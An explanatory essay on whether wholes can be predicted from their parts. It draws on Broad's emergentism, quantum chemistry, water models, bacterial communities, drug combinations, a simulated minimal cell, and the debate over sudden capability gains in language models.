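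A single finite system has no such problem, at least in the models these proofs use. Its energy levels are the eigenvalues of a finite matrix, which a computer can in principle find to any accuracy. The matrix may be enormous, with about 10³⁰ rows for a ten-by-ten grid of two-state particles. Gu and colleagues accept that most scientists regard finite systems with finite energy as computable. They reply that physicists can understand real materials only through ideas such as phase transitions, which strictly apply only to infinite systems. They may be right about understanding, but that doesn't make the finite system's behaviour any less deducible.

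*The Complexity of Thermalization in Finite Quantum Systems* (Devulapalli, Mooney and Watson, 2025) shows how hard it can be to deduce whether a measurable quantity, averaged over unlimited time, comes close to a given value. Infinite versions of this problem are undecidable. For a finite chain, a computer can always find the answer, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. This is true even if all the particles are alike and each interacts only with its neighbours. Computer scientists do not expect an efficient method to exist, even for a quantum computer, although Broad's archangel would not need one because its mathematical ability is unlimited.

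Some writers suspect that real finite systems can do things no program can calculate. *Definability in the Real Universe* (Cooper, 2011) reports that the logician Georg Kreisel suggested in 1970 that colliding bodies might compute a function that no program can, but gave no proof. Cooper thinks there may be no way to verify that anything in nature is incomputable. If so, Rosen's claim about organisms could not be verified either.

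### When small errors double

The third obstacle, the growth of small measurement errors, disappears if the predictor's knowledge is complete. One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part if the result is 1 or more. Starting from 1/7, the rule gives 2/7, 4/7, then 1/7 again, and the cycle repeats forever. Someone who measures the starting number as 0.143 is wrong by only about 0.00014, but the error doubles with each step. She predicts 0.216 after nine steps and 0.728 after twelve, but the correct answer both times is 1/7, or about 0.143. Each extra decimal place in her measurement allows only about three more steps of useful prediction.

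Weather forecasters face a problem of this kind because their measurements have limited precision, but the archangel knows every digit. Even if the digits go on forever without a pattern, he needs only a finite number of them to predict any given step.

Sensitivity to small errors is also separate from the lack of a shortcut. When a number is repeatedly doubled and only the fractional part is kept, the result after n steps is the fractional part of 2ⁿ times the starting number, so anyone who knows the starting number exactly can calculate the result without working through each step. In the Game of Life, the starting cells are easy to know exactly, but the R-pentomino still seems to have no shortcut.

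The systems that Cubitt and colleagues constructed are also extremely sensitive. An arbitrarily small change in the interactions can switch one of them back and forth between gapped and gapless any number of times. The researchers regard this sensitivity as, in a sense, the source of the undecidability. But they specify the interactions exactly, with finite formulas, so more precise knowledge would not help.

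### Anderson on reducing and reconstructing

The physicist Philip W. Anderson argued in his 1972 essay *More Is Different* that the ability to reduce everything to simple laws "does not imply the ability to start from those laws and reconstruct the universe" (quoted in Bédard and Bergeron, *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, 2022). He gave scale and complexity as the reasons. In his view, each new level of complexity requires new concepts and laws, and finding them is as fundamental as any other research.

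One of his examples was ammonia. Its nitrogen atom sits to one side of a triangle of three hydrogen atoms, but the laws of physics are the same for both sides. The nitrogen passes from one side to the other tens of billions of times a second, so in a steady state it is equally likely to be on either side. A sugar molecule is much larger and practically never turns into its mirror image. Someone working only from the symmetry of the laws might expect each sugar molecule to be an even mixture of the two forms, but the sugar in plants has only one form. Quantum theory can explain why the change would take so long, but a physicist who had never seen a large molecule might not have thought to ask about it.

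This and the lack of shortcuts in the Game of Life support Anderson's claim if it is about what scientists can do. Read that way, his position is close to Simon's pragmatic holism. But according to Gu and colleagues, he also claimed that the behaviour of infinite systems cannot be deduced from their parts, even in principle. They found his examples largely speculative and offered their theorem as firmer support. The theorem supports a version of this second claim, because it rules out a general method for deducing the behaviour of the lattices, but it does not rule out deducing the behaviour of each lattice separately.

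### Carroll and Parola's kinds of emergence

Carroll and Parola classify emergence by how a large-scale description relates to a small-scale one. An astronomer could predict where the earth's centre of mass will be in a year in two ways. She could calculate where it is now and apply Newton's laws to it as a single point, or she could follow every particle in the earth for a year and then calculate the centre. If the two results agree, at least approximately, the large-scale description can be used to make predictions without the small-scale one. In every kind of emergence they list except the last, a rule gives the large-scale state from the small-scale one, and the two results agree.

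| Kind | What the large-scale description depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless | The small-scale state, with no division into parts | Classical mechanics, from quantum mechanics |
| Direct | Particular groups of parts, by a short rule | The earth's centre of mass |
| Incompressible | Particular groups of parts, by a rule hardly shorter than a list of cases | A glider |
| Nonlocal | Parts that may be widely scattered | A treaty between countries |
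| Augmented | The parts and also new variables that they do not determine | Some theories of consciousness |

Whether something is "incompressible" depends on the length of the shortest program that produces it. Bédard and Bergeron give the example of the first ten billion digits of π, which are compressible because a short formula generates them. According to Carroll and Parola, the definition of a glider can't be much shorter than a list of its patterns, although this list has only sixteen entries. Their distinction differs from Bedau's because a short program can take a long time to run. The R-pentomino's state after 1,103 steps can be described briefly by giving the rules, the five starting cells and the number of steps, but there is apparently no quick way to derive it. Carroll and Parola count the glider as incompressible, but its future position is easy to calculate.

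The factor σ, which would make electrons behave differently in brains, is of the nonlocal kind if it adds no new variables. Broad's special law for silver chloride would be similar, since the parts would still determine what happens. Augmented emergence allows the same state of the parts to occur with different states of the whole, which Broad ruled out for chemical compounds. Carroll and Parola see no reason in present-day physics to expect augmented emergence.

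The smell of ammonia does not fit easily into this classification. For the first four kinds, Carroll and Parola take the rule that connects the two descriptions as given, so a computer can simulate the particles and then apply the rule. Broad asked whether the archangel could discover that rule from the particles alone. The archangel can do so for the centre of mass, which is an average of positions, but not, according to Broad, for the smell.

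## Tests in chemistry and biology

Broad left it to scientists to find out whether chemistry and life need laws of their own. In 1925 he thought water gave some reason to suspect that chemistry does. He argued that nothing chemists knew about oxygen, by itself or combined with anything except hydrogen, gave them "the least reason" to suppose that it would combine with hydrogen at all. What they knew about hydrogen apart from oxygen didn't help either.

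This was too pessimistic even for 1925. Chemists knew that hydrogen combines with sulphur to form hydrogen sulphide, H₂S, and that oxygen and sulphur form similar compounds with many metals. Broad's rules let the predictor use both facts, which together suggest there might be a compound H₂O. But the same method fails for water's boiling point. Hydrogen telluride boils at about −2 °C, hydrogen selenide at −41 °C and hydrogen sulphide at −60 °C. A chemist who continued this series to oxygen would expect water to boil at around −70 °C, about 170 degrees too low. To do better, she would have to know why atoms combine and how the resulting molecules attract one another.

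### The chemical bond

Two years after Broad's book, the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London explained why two hydrogen atoms bind. They relied on what physicists had learned from single atoms: the charges of the electron and proton, Schrödinger's equation, and the exclusion principle, which keeps two electrons with the same spin out of the same state.

Suppose a is the lowest state of an electron around one proton, and b is the same state around the other. Electrons are all alike, so "electron 1 in a, electron 2 in b" and the reverse are equally good descriptions, and the state of the pair is either their sum or their difference. The two possible energies are

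E₊ = 2E₀ + (Q + A)/(1 + S²) and E₋ = 2E₀ + (Q − A)/(1 − S²).

E₀ is the energy of a single atom, S measures how much a and b overlap, Q is the electrical energy the atoms would have if each electron stayed with its own proton, and A comes from the possibility that the electrons have changed places. At moderate distances A is negative and much larger in magnitude than Q. E₊ is then lower than the energy of two separate atoms, so atoms in that state bind. E₋ is higher, so atoms in that state repel each other. The exclusion principle allows the lower energy only if the electrons have opposite spins. A third atom can't join in the same way, because its electron would have the same spin as one of the first two. Dalton's theory of atoms could not explain facts of this kind.

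The method gives a bond about two-thirds as strong as the real one, roughly 3.1 electronvolts instead of 4.7. In 1968 Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz calculated a bond strength that differed from the best measurement by about one part in ten thousand. When Gerhard Herzberg repeated the measurement in 1970, his result agreed with the calculation. Water has ten electrons instead of two and requires more approximations, but chemists can now calculate the angle between its bonds, about 104.5 degrees, to within a fraction of a degree.

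In *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (1992), the philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued that the quantum theory of the chemical bond, not a philosophical objection, ended the movement Broad belonged to. He took the emergentists to believe in configurational forces, which would act only on particles arranged in certain ways. He thought this idea was coherent and could have been true. But quantum theory explained bonding with electrical forces that act however particles are arranged, and molecular biology later removed much of the support emergentists had found in living things.

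The dates fit McLaughlin's account, and he seems right that it took physics to show that salt and silver chloride were bad examples. Why philosophers lost interest is less clear, because Hempel, Oppenheim and Nagel were also attacking the idea on logical grounds. Eric Scerri, a philosopher of chemistry, replied in 2007 that McLaughlin had not made a convincing case that chemistry has been reduced to physics.

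Robin Hendry, another philosopher of chemistry, has a more specific objection about molecular structure. Ethanol and dimethyl ether molecules each contain two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, but ethanol boils at 78 °C and the ether at −24 °C. The full quantum equation for these nine nuclei and 26 electrons is the same for both substances, because it includes only the particles and the electrical forces between them. To study ethanol, chemists fix the nuclei in the positions they have in ethanol and then calculate what the electrons do. Hendry concludes that chemists assume the structure instead of deriving it, which leaves open the possibility that structure is emergent.

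This is a good objection to anyone who thinks a list of particles is enough to predict a substance. It matters less for Broad's requirement, because Broad lets the predictor know how the particles are arranged. Chemists can also find possible structures by calculating the energy for many positions of the nuclei and looking for arrangements in which any small movement would raise the energy. Ethanol and the ether are two such arrangements, and which of them a sample contains depends on how it was made.

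Hendry could answer that the real assumption is fixing the nuclei at all, since nuclei in quantum theory have no exact positions. Chemists justify it by noting that even the lightest nucleus is about 1,800 times as heavy as an electron, so it moves much more slowly. That explains why the approximation works so well, but not fully why a molecule has one structure instead of a mixture of several, which is the question Anderson raised about sugar.

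### Liquid water from pairs and triples

A correct description of a single water molecule isn't enough to predict that water is liquid at room temperature. That depends on the forces between molecules, and physicists spent more than seventy years trying to calculate the effects of those forces from basic principles. In *Predictions of the properties of water from first principles* (2007), Bukowski, Szalewicz and colleagues reported that they had done so "without any fitting to experimental data".

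They applied the expansion into single, pair and triple terms to energy. *The water force field from first principles*, by team members Groenenboom and van der Avoird, describes the procedure. The team used quantum theory to calculate the binding energy of two water molecules in more than 2,500 relative positions, and the additional energy of three molecules in about three times as many. They then fitted a formula to these energies so that a computer could quickly find the energy of any pair or triple. The triples matter because each molecule slightly shifts the electric charge in its neighbours, which changes how strongly they attract others.

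To simulate the liquid, the computer adds up the terms for all the molecules, calculates the force on each, moves it a tiny distance, and repeats this many times. Even a box of 256 molecules contains 32,640 pairs and 2,763,520 triples. Bukowski and colleagues found excellent agreement with experiments both for two molecules and for the liquid.

Their model treated each molecule as rigid, as *Toward a universal water model* (2012) explains. It used coupled-cluster theory, a very accurate method, for the pairs, but a cruder method for the triples, in which each electron responds only to the average effect of the others. The 2012 paper introduced a model with flexible molecules and coupled-cluster calculations for both pairs and triples. It also tested the pair and triple terms on water vapour, where they correctly predicted how far the pressure departs from that of an ideal gas over a range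 of temperatures.

A later model, MB-pol, also starts from coupled-cluster energies for pairs and triples and uses a simpler formula for the effects of larger groups. The simpler formula works because those effects are small. *On the representation of many-body interactions in water* (2015) puts the four-molecule terms at about 1 percent of the total pair interaction on average. *On the accuracy of the MB-pol many-body potential for water* (2016) compares the model's results with measurements on vapour, liquid and ice. According to this paper, only MB-pol and its predecessor, among models of this kind, had by then consistently given the right properties in all three phases in simulations that also treated the nuclei by quantum theory.

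*Aqueous Solution Chemistry In Silico and the Role of Data Driven Approaches* (2024) points out that MB-pol was developed without directly using the structure or thermodynamic properties of liquid water. Agreement with experiment on these properties therefore tests whether small groups of molecules are enough to predict the liquid.

In *q-AQUA*, Yu, Qu and colleagues (2022) also calculated the four-molecule terms at the coupled-cluster level. They tested the model on clusters of six molecules and compared the liquid's molecular spacing and diffusion rate with experiment. They wrote that no earlier water model had been strictly from first principles, which contradicts the 2007 paper's claim. The disagreement is probably about the approximate formulas that earlier models used for larger groups. None of this suggests that anyone adjusted the 2007 model to match measurements of the liquid.

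Knowledge of the whole could also have helped in a subtler way. The model's designers already knew how water behaves, so they would have looked for an error if the model had predicted the wrong density, but they might not have looked if it was right for the wrong reasons. This worry is less serious than it would be for a model with many adjustable numbers, because coupled-cluster theory is a general method that chemists also use for other molecules. Luck also seems unlikely to produce the right answers for vapour, liquid and ice together.

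The prediction answers Broad's point about water fairly directly. The energies of the pairs and triples come from a theory of electrons and nuclei that physicists could test on other substances, and the properties of the liquid follow from those energies. Someone with enough computing power could therefore have predicted much about water without ever observing it.

### Which bacteria survive together

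Biologists have no theory of bacterial communities comparable to quantum mechanics, so they have had to learn by experiment how pairs of species behave. In *Community structure follows simple assembly rules in microbial microcosms*, Friedman, Higgins and Gore (2017) grew up to eight species of soil bacteria together to see which would survive. According to the paper's supplement, they mixed the species and put them through five cycles, each consisting of 48 hours of growth and a 1,500-fold dilution with fresh food. Then they spread the cells on plates and counted the colonies, which look different for each species.

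Their rule predicts that a species will survive in a group if and only if it coexists with each of the other survivors when the two are paired. *Mortality causes universal changes in microbial community composition* gives an example with three species. In pairs, two of the species coexist, but the third drives out either one. The rule correctly predicts that only the third will survive when all three are together.

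For groups of three species, the pair results predicted survival with about 90 percent accuracy. For groups of seven or eight, Friedman and colleagues reached similar accuracy only by adding the results of the three-species experiments. Even 90 percent accuracy allows many mistakes about whole communities. If the prediction for each species had an independent 90 percent chance of being right, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time.

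Later experiments have supported the rule in several settings. In the mortality paper, the experimenters varied how much of the culture they discarded in each cycle, and the rule missed only one outcome for their group of three. *Interspecies bacterial competition regulates community assembly in the C. elegans intestine* describes feeding a small worm all 20 possible trios from six species. Results from pairs predicted which communities formed in its gut, but results from single-species cultures did not. In *Community composition of microbial microcosms follows simple assembly rules at evolutionary timescales*, Meroz, Tovi and colleagues (2021) followed 87 communities of two or three species for about 400 generations. The species evolved and the mix usually changed, but the changes in trios were consistent with those in pairs.

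Predictions have been less accurate in other experiments. In *Evolution of One Species Increases Resistance to Invasion*, researchers grew the bacterium *E. coli* and yeast with various competing bacteria. The pair results were inconsistent with 8 of 36 three-species cultures (22 percent), in all eight because yeast unexpectedly survived. *Multi-Replicated Enrichment Communities as a Model System in Microbial Ecology* notes that the rule becomes less reliable as communities grow.

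Perhaps the strongest evidence against the claim that complete knowledge of the parts allows prediction of the whole comes from experiments that started with whole communities. In *Emergent coexistence in multispecies microbial communities* (2023), Chang, Bajić and colleagues took species that lived together stably in 12 laboratory communities and tested hundreds of pairs under the same conditions. Usually one species drove out the other. The researchers concluded that coexistence in these communities is emergent.

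By Broad's definition, this conclusion is premature. Knowing which species survives in a pair is much less than complete knowledge of the pair. A standard model of competition, the Lotka–Volterra equations, makes the difference clear. Let N₁, N₂ and N₃ be the amounts of three species, and suppose that

dN₁/dt = N₁(1 − N₁ − 0.2N₂ − 0.2N₃),

dN₂/dt = N₂(1 − N₂ − 0.2N₁ − 0.2N₃),

dN₃/dt = N₃(1 − N₃ − 0.7N₁ − 0.7N₂).

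These numbers are illustrative. Every pair coexists: species 1 and 2 settle at about 0.83 each, and species 1 and 3 at about 0.93 and 0.35. The rule therefore predicts that all three will survive together. But when species 1 and 2 are both at 0.83, they lower species 3's growth rate by 0.7 × 1.67, or about 1.17. This is more than its maximum growth rate of 1, so species 3 dies out.

No term in the equations involves all three species, so there is no three-way interaction to discover. An experimenter who had measured the amounts of each species in every pair, and had reason to trust the equations, could calculate all the coefficients and predict the extinction. She could not predict it if she had recorded only which species survived, just as someone who knew only that each part of the enzyme pathway was stable could not predict how the whole pathway would behave.

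The equations may be wrong for real bacteria, which can change their surroundings in ways that don't show up when species are grown in pairs. One species might release an acid that a second turns into food for a third. A biologist could still discover this without growing the three together, by studying what each species consumes and releases. *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* observes that ecologists still usually picture a community as a network of pairwise interactions, even though they know other mechanisms may be involved. The failures of this picture are a reason to look for better laws before concluding that none exist.

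### Combinations of drugs

Doctors treat tuberculosis and many cancers with several drugs at once, and they can't test every combination. Ten drugs at three doses each allow more than a million combinations, but only 405 of these involve exactly two drugs. If the effects of pairs were enough to predict the effects of larger combinations, researchers could measure the pairs and calculate the rest.

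Katzir, Cokol and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of ultra-high-order antibiotic combinations based on pairwise interactions*, tested the dose model, which predicts the effect of a drug combination from measurements of single drugs and pairs. Researchers measure each drug's effect at different doses, then measure pairs at a few doses to estimate how much each drug raises or lowers the other's effective dose. For a larger combination, they calculate all the effective doses together and multiply the drugs' effects at those doses. The model had already worked for three and four drugs. Katzir and colleagues tried up to ten antibiotics on *E. coli* and up to five tuberculosis drugs on the bacterium that causes the disease, and the predictions were accurate even where the drugs strongly helped or hindered one another.

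A simpler formula requires measuring each pair at only one dose. Zimmer, Tendler and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction of drug cocktail effects when the number of measurements is limited*, tested all 63 combinations of six chemotherapy drugs on each of two cancer cell lines. *Drug Combinations* gives the prediction for N drugs as the product of all the gᵢⱼ, raised to the power 1/(N − 1), where gᵢⱼ is the fraction of growth that remains with drugs i and j together. The exponent corrects for each drug appearing in N − 1 pairs. The formula predicted much of the variation in the data, but only for the doses at which the researchers had measured the pairs.

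Tekin, White and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Prevalence and patterns of higher-order drug interactions in Escherichia coli* (2018). They tested eight antibiotics at three doses each in combinations of up to five, including 13,608 combinations of five. Effects beyond those expected from smaller combinations became more common as the number of drugs increased, and the larger combinations often worked less well than expected.

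The two approaches may conflict less than they seem to, because they use different composition laws. For three drugs, the expectation in the 2018 study is roughly

g₁g₂₃ + g₂g₁₃ + g₃g₁₂ − 2g₁g₂g₃.

Suppose each drug alone leaves 80 percent of normal growth and each pair leaves 50 percent. For all three drugs together, this formula predicts 3 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.8³, or about 18 percent. Zimmer and colleagues' formula predicts the square root of 0.5³, or about 35 percent. A measurement of 35 percent would therefore match Zimmer and colleagues' prediction from the pairs, but would count as a large three-drug effect under the other formula.

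The three-drug effect may therefore come only from the choice of formula, as it did with the tinted glass. The dose model's success with ten drugs is good evidence that pairs contain most of the necessary information, at least for the drugs in that study. The 2018 results show that a standard formula often doesn't extract that information. The same data could be used to check whether the dose model would also account for most of those results.

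All these experiments, even those on single drugs, measured effects on living bacteria or cancer cells, so nobody has predicted these effects from the drugs and the cells studied separately. The parts here are the drugs, and the cell belongs to the surroundings.

### A simulated cell

A cell is a much harder test. JCVI-syn3A is a bacterium with a synthetic genome, which researchers derived from a natural species by removing genes not needed in the laboratory. It has 493 genes, is less than half a micrometre across and divides about every 100 minutes. *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer model of it with more than 7,000 reactions.

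They calculated the cell's metabolism with rate equations like those used for the enzyme pathway, and treated gene copying and protein making as chance events. In one version, which ignored where molecules were, they followed 207 simulated cells through a whole cell cycle. In another, they tracked the position of every large molecule, but this took so much computing that they simulated only eight cells for 20 minutes each.

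The information in the model came from several kinds of source.

| Information | Source | Does it come from JCVI-syn3A itself? |
|---|---|---|
| How fast a protein called DnaA attaches to DNA | Experiments on single molecules outside any cell | No |
| Most other reaction rates | Experiments on molecules from related organisms | No |
| Starting concentrations of small molecules | Mostly scaled from measurements on *E. coli* | No, but from other living cells |
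| Number of copies of most proteins | Counts from JCVI-syn3A | Yes |
| Cell size and positions of ribosomes, which make proteins | Electron microscope images of JCVI-syn3A | Yes |
| How readily the cell reads each gene | Estimates weighted by the protein counts | Yes |
| Number of copies of three enzymes | Measured counts, which the team raised towards those in other bacteria | Partly |

Some of the information from the living cell fits Broad's rules, since protein counts and ribosome positions are facts about the proportions and arrangement of the parts. The rates at which the cell reads its genes break the rules, because they describe what the parts do inside the whole, and the team inferred them partly from the result. Thornburg and colleagues count it as a success that most proteins roughly doubled in number over a cell cycle. But they had used the protein counts to set how readily the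 cell reads each gene, so the doubling is a weaker test than it appears.

The team also raised the counts of three enzymes. Two of them, which help make the cell's membrane, had slowed its growth in the simulations. The team suspected that the standard method had undercounted them, as it often does with proteins embedded in membranes. The team raised the third, which breaks down sugar, from 227 copies to 775 based on its concentration in *E. coli*. These corrections are reasonable, but someone predicting growth without having seen the living cell would have had less reason to think that slow growth was an error.

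Knowledge of the parts is also incomplete. Biologists don't clearly understand what 87 of the cell's 452 protein-coding genes do. The team included some reactions without knowing which protein carries out each one, and reasoned from the whole to the parts by assuming that one of these 87 genes encodes it.

The simulated cells doubled their surface area in 97 minutes on average, while real populations double in 105. The comparison isn't exact, because the simulated figure covers only healthy cells and the measured one covers a whole population, grown in a richer medium. Messenger RNA, the short-lived copies of genes that cells use to make proteins, had an average half-life of 1.97 minutes in the version with positions and 3.4 minutes in the version without them. The first figure is close to the 2 minutes biologists had measured in a related bacterium.

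Some behaviour really did follow from measurements outside the cell. Copying of the chromosome begins after DnaA proteins have formed a chain near its starting point. The chain grows at a rate of

kₒₙ[DnaA] − kₒ𝒻𝒻,

where [DnaA] is the concentration of the protein and the two constants, for attachment and detachment, come from the single-molecule experiments. If the cell makes DnaA faster than it grows, the concentration rises and another round of copying is likely to begin before the cell divides. In the simulations this happened in 141 of 174 healthy cells. Nobody had directly observed repeated copying in JCVI-syn3A, but when the team measured its DNA, they found that it does occur. They got the amount wrong, however. Growing cells had more than three times as many starting points as end points on their chromosomes, while the model allowed at most twice as many, because it didn't let a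 new round begin until the first had finished.

The model also predicted that about 16 percent of cells would stop growing. The cell gets two molecules of a substance called PEP from each molecule of glucose and has to use one to import the next glucose molecule. If other reactions use more than half the PEP, the cell gradually loses its ability to take in glucose. When the team added a gene that researchers had removed from the natural species, the simulated cells recovered. The team had not yet tried this in living cells. Doing so would be a stricter test than the others, because nobody could have adjusted the model to fit a cell that did not yet exist.

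Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, extended the spatial simulation to the whole cell cycle, including division. The model gives the correct ratio of DNA replication starting points to end points, and matches measurements of the doubling time, the half-lives of messenger RNA, and the numbers of proteins and ribosomes. It includes proteins that pull DNA into loops to separate the two copies of the chromosome. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* describes this process in more detail.

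The newer model is more complete, but it also depends on observations of the living cell. Images of growing cells constrain how the simulated cell grows, so its doubling time is probably not an independent prediction. The Illinois News Bureau, part of the university where much of the team works, reported that experiments "repeatedly guided and tested" the work and allowed the scientists to refine it. This is a sensible way to build a model, but it makes it hard to tell how much anyone could have predicted without observing the cell.

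The simulations are therefore better evidence about the vertical condition than the horizontal one. Much of what the cell does follows from roughly how its parts behave inside it, and the researchers needed no additional law of life. They haven't shown that studying the parts outside the cell would reveal how all of them behave inside it. The simulations' failures so far have ordinary explanations, such as missing reactions and an overly strict rule about copying DNA.

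### Accuracy and use of the whole

In the table below, "information from the whole" means observations of the system that the researchers were trying to predict.

| Case | What they knew | What they predicted | Accuracy | Information from the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen molecule | Quantum theory, tested on single atoms | Strength of the bond | About two-thirds of the real value with the 1927 method; matched a new measurement by 1970 | No |
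| Liquid water, 2007 | Calculated energies of pairs and triples | Properties of the liquid | Excellent agreement, according to the team | None in the fitting, though they knew the answers |
| Three soil bacteria | Which pairs coexist | Which species survive | About 90 percent | No |
| Seven or eight soil bacteria | Outcomes for pairs and trios | Which species survive | Similar to trios; pairs alone did worse | No |
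| Yeast, *E. coli* and a competitor | Outcomes for pairs | Which species survive | Inconsistent with 8 of 36 cultures | No |
| Up to ten antibiotics | Single drugs, and pairs at a few doses | Growth of *E. coli* | Accurate, including strong interactions | No |
| Up to five antibiotics, 2018 | Effects of smaller combinations | Growth of *E. coli* | Unexpected effects more common with more drugs | No |
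| Minimal cell, 2022 | Reaction rates, mostly from other organisms, and protein counts | Growth and copying of DNA | Doubling in 97 minutes, against 105; DNA ratio at most 2, against more than 3 | Yes, including protein counts and gene-reading rates |
| Minimal cell, 2026 | Similar information, plus images of growing cells | The whole cell cycle | Matches the DNA ratio, doubling time and several other measurements | Yes, including images that constrain growth |

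## Whether sudden capability gains in AI models are real and predictable

Biologists who simulate a cell lack many facts about its parts. The developers of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can read every part of it, yet new models have repeatedly surprised them. A language model is a very long formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers split huge amounts of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Developers train the model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to lower the loss. A loss of 2.2 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 11 percent. Scaling a model means training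 a new one with more parameters, more text or both, which takes more computation.

An AI model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls along a smooth curve as the model grows. Researchers have confirmed this over a more than ten-million-fold range. Predicting what a model with a given loss can do is much harder.

### Abilities that small models lack

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They inferred that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their evidence was dozens of published tests on which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 (2020) scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. On Word in Context, a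 test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that its design or training method was to blame. But PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters and about eight times as much training computation, beat chance without a major design change.

This definition differs from Broad's, which concerns deduction from complete knowledge of the parts. A small language model is a separate, simpler whole rather than a part of a large one, and Broad would let his predictor study it along with everything else. Wei and colleagues' predictor has only a curve of small models' scores. If she fails, someone who knew more about those models might still succeed.

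The absence of an ability in small models doesn't show that nobody could have predicted it. Suppose the fabric of a round hot-air balloon weighs 100 grams per square metre, and each cubic metre of hot air lifts 250 grams. Balloons less than 2.4 metres across stay on the ground, and larger ones rise. Someone who recorded only whether each balloon rose would find no trend among the small ones, but someone who put them on a scale could work out the size at which they would take off.

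Wei and colleagues noted that better training text can lower the model size at which an ability appears. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA later outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, because its developers trained it on more text and filtered that text better.

### Scoring whole answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer needs 20 correct tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p²⁰.

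| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens out of 20 | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last column stays close to zero below 0.80 and then rises sharply. At 0.70, a model gets about 8 answers in 10,000 right, so it has a 45 percent chance of scoring zero on a 1,000-question test and appearing to have no ability at all.

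*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives an example of the same effect on a smaller scale. Models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1, 8 and 80 percent of three-digit additions right. If each answer has three digits and errors are independent, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of these figures, or about 22, 43 and 93 percent. Accuracy per digit therefore did not accelerate, since it rose by about 19 points per doubling of model size at first and about 13 points per doubling afterwards. Part of the apparent jump comes from having no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

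Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on whole answers jumped as model size increased. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, removed or changed to correct an answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model was slightly better than chance on whole answers.

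Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under just two scores, one that requires the exact answer and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. This figure would mean little if nearly every task used those two scores, but BIG-Bench often applies several to the same task. The rest appeared under two other scores and might not appear under a smoother one. Stronger evidence came from a model called LaMDA, whose sudden jumps disappeared when they scored it using the probabilities it gave to each option. They also created apparent jumps deliberately. Small networks that read handwritten digits improved gradually with size, but seemed to gain the skill suddenly when a set of images counted as correct only if the network got every one right.

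### What a smoother score leaves unexplained

Users often care about the whole answer. A bank transfer will not reach the right account if one digit of the account number is wrong, even if the other 19 are right. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) reply in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the score that matters in practice may have a threshold. They are right, but an important gain can still be predictable. Anyone who knows the accuracy per token can calculate the last column of the table from the first, much as logarithms made the tinted glass predictable.

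The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not true. If a model gets 80 percent of tokens right and all its errors fall in the same fifth of its answers, 80 percent of its answers are entirely correct, rather than the 1 percent calculated by assuming independence. A forecaster therefore needs to know how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

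A score that improves smoothly may also measure the wrong thing. If the correct sum is 2,000, an answer of 1,999 has four wrong digits but is off by only 1, while 9,000 has one wrong digit and is off by 7,000. The share of correct digits can therefore rise gradually without the model's ability to add improving gradually.

Wei and colleagues had already raised the issue of scoring in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among models whose scores stayed near chance, but they wrote that this improvement did not indicate the model size at which scores would start to rise. Schaeffer and colleagues said they had not shown that emergent abilities are impossible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers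 have also found sharp changes under continuous scores.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that combining easy and hard questions can create another false threshold. Suppose five models of increasing size get 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent of the easy questions right. On an equal number of hard questions, which have a tempting wrong answer, they get 20, 10, 0, 0 and 0 percent. Their overall scores are 25, 25, 25, 30 and 35 percent. With four options per question, guessing would score 25 percent on average, so the first three models seem to be guessing, even though their accuracy rises steadily on the easy questions and falls steadily on the hard ones.

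### Abilities that appear at a certain loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence that a threshold can remain when the scoring method changes. The team trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested three of these, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, repeatedly during training. Another 28 had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on different amounts of text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 sets of test questions, whatever their size.

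On eight of these sets, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, two exams and two sets of mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the exams, this was also true when the team measured the probability of the correct option instead of counting correct answers.

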